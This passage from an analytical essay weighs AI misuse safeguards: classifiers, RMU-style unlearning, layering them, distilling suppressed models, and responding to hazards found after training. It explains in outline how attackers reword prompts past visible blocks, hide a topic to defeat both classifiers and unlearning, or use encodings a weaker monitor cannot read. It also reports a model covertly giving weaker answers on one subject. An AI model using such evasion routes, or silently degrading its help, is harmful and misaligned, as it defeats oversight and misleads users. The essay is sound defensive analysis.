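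Visible blocks have the drawback of showing an attacker which prompts failed, so the attacker can keep rewording them until one passes. A suppressed model that gives confident wrong answers provides much less feedback.

### When both safeguards fail on the same request

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. Its classifier misses 5% of them, and its suppression would fail on 20%. These numbers are invented.

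The classifier alone lets 50 requests through. If the two safeguards fail independently, suppression also fails on 20% of those 50, so the attacker gets useful answers to 10. But if all 50 are among the 200 requests on which suppression fails, the attacker gets useful answers to all of them, and suppression adds no protection.

In general, the number of useful answers is

*N*·*c*·*s*,

where *N* is the number of harmful requests, *c* is the share the classifier misses, and *s* is the share of those missed requests on which suppression also fails. The overall failure rate of 20% tells us *s* only if the failures are independent. If suppression failed on half the missed requests, 25 would succeed.

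Even if their failures are independent, suppression stops far fewer requests behind a classifier than on its own. On an unprotected model, it would stop 800 of the 1,000 requests. Behind the classifier, it stops 40 of the 50 that the classifier misses. Legitimate users lose just as much knowledge either way, so a provider could find suppression worthwhile on an unprotected model but not on one with a good classifier.

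The calculation also treats the requests as fixed, but attackers learn from their failures. Suppose each new wording has a 5% chance of passing the classifier and, independently, a 20% chance of defeating suppression. An attacker who starts over each time needs 100 attempts on average. If the attacker can instead keep a wording that passes the classifier and change only the part aimed at suppression, the average falls to about 25 attempts, 20 to pass the classifier and 5 to defeat suppression. Layers are most valuable when getting past one doesn't make the other easier to attack.

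### Would RMU catch what a classifier misses?

RMU and classifiers both depend on recognising the topic, so a prompt that hides it could defeat both. Łucki and colleagues' prefixes got past RMU this way, and a probe reading the same model's activations might fail for the same reason.

A provider could make the overlap worse by training a probe on a model that had already undergone RMU. Scrambled activations should be easy to recognise, so the probe might learn to detect the scrambling instead of the hazard. It would then flag requests where suppression had worked and miss those where it had failed.

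Suppression may share fewer weaknesses with a separate classifier. Many of the published tricks against suppression, such as irrelevant filler and solved examples, leave the hazardous question readable in the prompt, so a classifier should have a good chance of recognising it. An output detector can also catch the answer, whatever prompt produced it, and Sharma and colleagues expected theirs to counter GCG strings and prompts with many examples.

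Suppression could help against attacks that exploit a weak classifier. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker and a capable model might communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. The capable model still has to interpret the request, which might trigger RMU. But RMU targets the activations at one layer, so it might not be triggered if the model interprets the request only in later layers.

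Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, their probe's scores correlated less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers. A safeguard that uses the main model's activations can therefore catch some attacks that a separate detector misses, even though both look for the same hazard. This is some indirect evidence that RMU, which also works on those activations, might complement a separate classifier in the same way. RMU would probably add less to a system that already has a probe.

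These experiments didn't include a suppressed model, so they give no value for *s*. To measure it, a provider could collect the harmful requests that pass its classifiers and give them to two versions of the main model, one suppressed and one not. Graders would then compare the answers. Attackers should also be able to adapt to both safeguards together, since prompts designed only for the classifiers would make suppression look better than it is.

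### Suppression as a backup

A classifier that recognises the topic reliably can still fail because of mistakes in how it is deployed. During the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output detector had flagged an answer. A provider could also forget to connect the classifier to a new product. Suppression is in the model's weights, so it would still work in both cases.

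Suppression could also help when someone publishes a way past the classifier. With the invented effort budgets used earlier, 78% of casual misusers persist when a published bypass takes half an hour to use. If they also need five hours to get past suppression, about 6% persist. But if the classifier takes seven hours to defeat, only 3% persist even without suppression. That leaves few people for suppression to deter, so it is most useful to a provider while its classifier is easy to bypass.

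This suggests keeping a suppressed version in reserve. The provider could normally serve the full model behind classifiers, then switch public users to the suppressed version when it discovers a serious bypass. Storing both versions would cost little with RMU. Legitimate users would lose boundary knowledge during the days or weeks of repair, but for most of them that would still be better than losing the whole model. The provider would have to prepare the suppressed version in advance, and suppression would offer no protection until the provider noticed the bypass.

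A provider could also send flagged requests to a suppressed copy of the current model instead of to an older one. Users whose requests were flagged by mistake would then keep more of the current model's general ability. But the copy would still hold the hazardous knowledge, so a determined attacker might prefer it to Opus 4.8. The arrangement also wouldn't add any protection against misses, because the full model would still answer any request the classifier failed to flag.

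## When a hazard is recognised only after training

Filtering controls which documents a model learns from, so it can't change a model that has finished training. The hazardous text has already altered the weights, and the provider must train again on filtered data to get the benefit. It may be able to save some work by restarting from a copy saved before most of the hazardous text appeared. That means repeating only the last part of the run if the text was concentrated in a short final phase, but going back almost to the beginning if it appeared throughout. Either way, the provider must then repeat the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

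### A missed fact, a reclassified subject and an unexpected skill

A filter can miss a dangerous fact the provider meant to exclude. Even a filter as good as O'Brien and colleagues' term list, which missed 2% of hazardous documents in a test, would let through 2,000 of every 100,000. The provider can at least name the fact, so it can write a short forget set and questions to test whether the unlearning worked.

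A subject can also turn out to be dangerous after the provider has chosen the training data. Suppose researchers discover that a routine laboratory technique makes a pathogen much easier to produce. The model may have learned the technique from thousands of ordinary papers, and many biologists will want it to keep that knowledge.

Help with building advanced AI is a real but disputed example of such a hazard. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe the risk is. It added classifiers for work such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips. A developer is unlikely to have filtered all text about machine learning out of its model's training data.

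Finally, testing may reveal a skill that no document taught. ITPro reported that during testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found software vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. If nobody knew about these flaws, no training document described them, and the model must have found them by applying its general knowledge of code, which a filter has to leave in the training data.

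### Why facts are easier to suppress than skills

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ranks the targets of unlearning by how hard they are to trace to the training data. Individual training examples are the easiest to trace. General knowledge is harder because it comes from many documents. Dual-use knowledge is harder still, since the danger depends on who uses it and why. The hardest targets are capabilities that a model builds by combining basic abilities such as language understanding and reasoning.

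A missed fact is near the easy end of this ranking. If a model can't work the fact out, as with the result of a particular experiment, a forget set can cover the ways people are likely to ask for it. The provider can also keep the forget set narrow, which should limit the damage to boundary knowledge.

Skills are among the hardest hazards to unlearn. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that rebuilds security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. Unlearning a forget set of published exploits would leave those concepts intact, and adding the concepts to the set would damage the model's ordinary programming ability.

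Suppose, hypothetically, that suppression blocks any one way of reaching a result 80% of the time. If there are three ways, and suppression blocks each independently, it blocks all three only 51% of the time. With ten ways, that falls to 11%. A provider that tested only the most obvious way would overestimate how often suppression works.

Suppressing a skill can also make a model less safe in other ways. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws elsewhere. A programmer using such a model for ordinary work could produce less secure software.

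These arguments are not based on measurements of how often models rebuild suppressed abilities, and partial suppression may still help. A model that has to work out an attack from first principles needs more steps, which gives it more chances to make a mistake and gives a classifier more text to examine. This advantage probably shrinks as models get better at reasoning.

General improvements to a model can strengthen a hazardous skill. Anthropic attributes the cyber skill of Opus 5 mainly to such improvements. The company had tried to reduce that skill in Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 without safeguards, the predecessor of Opus 5, was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. These comparisons don't test unlearning, but they suggest that a provider would have to suppress the skill again in every new model, and that this would get harder as general ability improved.

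### Five responses to a late hazard

The table compares a provider's options. The times for large models are rough estimates, because providers seem to have published no figures for suppression or distillation at that scale. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher.

| Response | What it needs | Time | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
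|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | A way to vet users | Hours to days | Other users lose the model or feature | Misuse by approved users, theft |
| Add or retrain a classifier | Harmful and harmless examples | Days to weeks | False alarms and a small running cost | Requests the classifier misses, theft |
| Suppress | A forget set, a retain set and tests | Days to weeks | Lost boundary knowledge | Bypasses, relearning, theft |
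| Retrain on filtered data | A filter that recognises the hazard | Months | A new training run | Missed documents, hazardous text in prompts, skills built from harmless data |
| Suppress, then distil | A well-suppressed teacher and much of the training data | Weeks to months | A large part of a training run | Whatever the teacher still reveals |

Restricting access is the only response that doesn't require the provider to understand the hazard first. It works equally well whether the hazard is a fact, a subject or a skill, but many people lose access to abilities unrelated to the hazard. A provider can restrict access for a few days while it finds out what the model can do, and for longer if the other responses fail.

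A classifier is usually the next step. A provider can adjust one within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Classifiers also work better than suppression for skills, because they can block a request for a working attack without making the model worse at reading code.

The unlearning run can be quick, at least on the small models Wang and colleagues used. Writing the forget set and testing for bypasses, boundary damage and lost refusals would probably take longer.

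Retraining on filtered data gives lasting protection against a hazardous fact that the original filter missed, but it may do almost nothing about a hazardous skill. An improved filter would have to identify whatever produced the skill, and testing a finished model doesn't reveal that. The provider could spend months training a new model and find that it has the same skill.

### Distilling a suppressed model

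Suppression followed by distillation is a compromise between leaving the knowledge in the weights and retraining on filtered data. The case for it starts with an experiment on the limits of suppression. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages.

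This is as good a result as unlearning through a model's outputs could achieve. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

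These results are stronger evidence for the inherency position than the failure of any particular loss function. The bilingual model had an ideal target and reached it, but its weights still held its knowledge of Korean. The experiment doesn't cover methods that target activations, such as RMU.

One possible remedy is for the provider to suppress the hazardous knowledge and then train a student with random weights to copy the suppressed model. The student should learn only what its teacher still expresses. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods and found that the students were much harder to retrain on the hazardous knowledge than their teachers. Some were almost as hard to retrain as a model that had never been trained on it.

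Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages a copy of the suppressed model and uses that copy as the student. If θ stands for the suppressed model's weights and *N* for random weights, the student starts with

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·*N*,

where α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weights to give up and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage, ideally until the student has at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material it should keep. A larger α makes the forbidden knowledge harder to restore but requires more training.

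At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data, so it counts as removal by the definition used so far. It used 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining needed and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. But Lee and colleagues got this result on synthetic tasks, using models with 100 million and 300 million parameters. The tasks were to remove Korean while keeping English, and to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

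Korean and English are much easier to separate than hazardous and harmless virology. The saving in compute may also be smaller than it sounds, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, which leaves out the extra compute needed to run the teacher at each distillation step. The saving in labels matters less if an automatic filter can label the data cheaply, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues.

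The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, after suppressing its WMDP biology or cybersecurity knowledge. In both subjects, UNDO made the suppression harder to reverse under several kinds of retraining attack. However, the model's score on the general exam was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

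UNDO had to use a mild setting, with α at 0.25. With α at 0.35, the model scored 37% on the general exam, compared with 55% for the original model, and at 0.6 it scored 25%, the level of guessing. Yet the comparison of UNDO with other methods on the synthetic tasks had used 0.6.

Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of its original training amount. At the 0.6 setting, the synthetic models had needed 20 to 35% of their original amount. For Gemma, that would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the team used. A large company could afford that much training. The explanation may well be right, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

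The quality of the suppression matters too. In the arithmetic experiment, the model suppressed with RMU answered 62% of the permitted problems and 6.8% of the forbidden ones. The model suppressed with MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly on forbidden material, answered 80% and 1.3%. The student that learned from the RMU model was easier to retrain than the one that learned from the MaxEnt model. A student can also copy its teacher's mistakes on harmless material, so distillation could make the loss of boundary knowledge permanent.

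For a closed provider, the main benefit would be protection if someone stole the weights or fine-tuned the model. Lee and colleagues tested only retraining attacks, so they don't show how the students respond to prompts. If a student never learned a fact, no prompt should elicit it, but the student might still use a document the user pasted in. Or it might have copied the teacher's tendency to fail on such material. Circuit-broken models failed in this way when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the answer.

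### Suppression as a stopgap

A provider that plans to retrain or distil can suppress the hazard in the meantime. If it distils, the suppressed model can serve as the teacher. The provider can also use the wait to find mistakes in the forget set. Attackers may expose knowledge that the set missed, and complaints from virologists may show that it was too broad. The provider can correct both problems before it passes them on to a student model.

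Whether the stopgap is worthwhile depends on how long it will be in use. Let *h* be the weekly harm that gets past the provider's other safeguards, *s* the share of it that suppression would prevent and *ℓ* the weekly loss to legitimate users. If suppression takes *t* weeks to prepare and the permanent replacement takes *T*, suppression is worthwhile when

(*s*·*h* − *ℓ*)·(*T* − *t*) > *K*,

where *K* is the one-off cost of the unlearning and testing. With invented numbers, suppose suppression takes three weeks to prepare, its weekly benefit exceeds its weekly loss by 2 units, and *K* is 20. If the replacement arrives after six weeks, the stopgap gains only 6 units and isn't worth the cost. If the replacement takes 26 weeks, it gains 46.

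This favours suppression before a full retraining run more than before a quick repair. An effective classifier weakens the case for a stopgap, because it leaves a smaller *h*. A provider that already has one might do better to skip suppression on the public model and use a suppressed copy only as a teacher.

Distillation could add little cost for a provider that already distils its large models into cheaper ones. The provider could suppress the hazard before the next distillation and get a small model that is harder to retrain to recover the hazardous knowledge. Distillation wouldn't change the large model, which users could still misuse and thieves could still steal. Distilling a replacement for the large model wouldn't help against theft either if the provider kept the suppressed teacher or the original on its servers without strong protection.

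### How testing shaped two releases

After testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic limited it to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic then released the less capable Opus 4.7 with new cyber safeguards, partly to learn from their use before any broad release of models like Mythos. It released such a model, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026, months after its first warning, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers reduce the model's performance on cyber tests to about that of Opus 4.8.

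OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it described Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the level above High in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI says the more widely released version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Both companies had found a skill that defenders also wanted, so restricting access made more sense than trying to suppress the skill for everyone. The restriction also gave Anthropic time to try out classifiers. We can't infer from either case what a provider would do about a hazardous fact that was missed before training and has little legitimate use. Suppression is better suited to that kind of fact.

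Frontier developers have apparently not reported using unlearning in any deployed model. In June 2025, Ren and colleagues found no commercial product that offered unlearning or claimed to use it, and none seems to have been announced since. The closest case is Anthropic's attempt to reduce the cyber abilities of Opus 4.7 by an undisclosed method. Developers may use unlearning without disclosing it, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that they have rejected it.

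Anthropic briefly weakened a public model on one subject without telling users when their requests were affected. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the original system card described hidden limits on help with frontier AI development. When the model detected such a request, it still answered, but less effectively than it could have. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

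Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the company apologised and made the limits visible. Flagged requests on this subject now go openly to an Opus model. This wasn't unlearning, because the limits applied only after the model detected the topic, and the same model could help without them. But suppression can also give users worse answers without warning, and might provoke the same reaction.

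A provider that suppresses a subject can avoid the charge of secrecy by announcing which subject it has weakened, without revealing the forget set. But Goldman also quotes critics who thought Anthropic was concentrating power by keeping the best help with AI research for itself, and they could make that complaint about visible limits too.

### What happens as hazards accumulate

New hazards will keep appearing, and a provider may have to suppress several in the same model. Barez and colleagues warn that each further round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged, so the losses accumulate. Even one hazard can take several rounds, because after the first attempt the provider may discover new ways for it to appear.

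Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that loses 3% of its usefulness in each round. After *n* rounds, the share that remains is

(1 − 0.03)ⁿ,

which is about 54% after 20 rounds. They describe this as a loss of up to 45%. The figure is arithmetic, not an experimental result, and it assumes that every round does the same proportional damage. They add that the loss per round is often much greater than 3%, especially for methods that change the weights or activations. Their main concern is a service that handles a constant stream of deletion requests, whereas a provider suppressing hazards might need only a few rounds before it replaces the model.

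A general exam could also miss much of the damage from repeated rounds of unlearning, as it did after a single round of RMU on Zephyr-7B. If a provider suppressed a branch of biology, then one of chemistry and later a kind of cyberattack, the exam score might fall slowly while the model became unreliable in one specialist field after another. After each round, the provider would need to repeat the boundary tests for every earlier subject and check that the new training hadn't restored knowledge it had already suppressed.

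A provider can avoid compounding side effects by returning to the original model each time and suppressing the full list of hazards together. Ren and colleagues suggest this approach and cite a study in which a random 5% of the forget set worked about as well as the whole set. The approach may therefore need little data, and a provider could add new hazards without the unlearning run growing in proportion. Suppressing more subjects would still damage more boundary knowledge, but the model wouldn't carry the side effects of every earlier run.

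This approach requires the provider to keep and protect the original, unsuppressed model. If the provider has trained the model further since the first suppression, it also has to repeat that training or lose the improvements. It may then be simpler to wait for the next model and suppress the whole list there.

Ren and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't change the weights. The provider keeps the forbidden material in a searchable database. When a prompt matches an entry, the system adds an instruction telling the model not to reveal it. To cover a new hazard, the provider only has to add an entry, so repeated additions don't damage the model's other abilities. The method depends on recognising the request and on the model obeying the instruction, so it has much the same weaknesses as a classifier combined with refusal training. Anyone who stole the database would also get a ready-made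 collection of hazardous material.

Published studies don't show how many rounds of unlearning a frontier model could withstand. Ren and colleagues say that most existing methods lose usefulness as unlearning requests accumulate, but the studies they cite deal mainly with invented facts and copyrighted text. A more relevant experiment would suppress several hazardous subjects one after another, then all at once, and test boundary knowledge and resistance to attack after each step.
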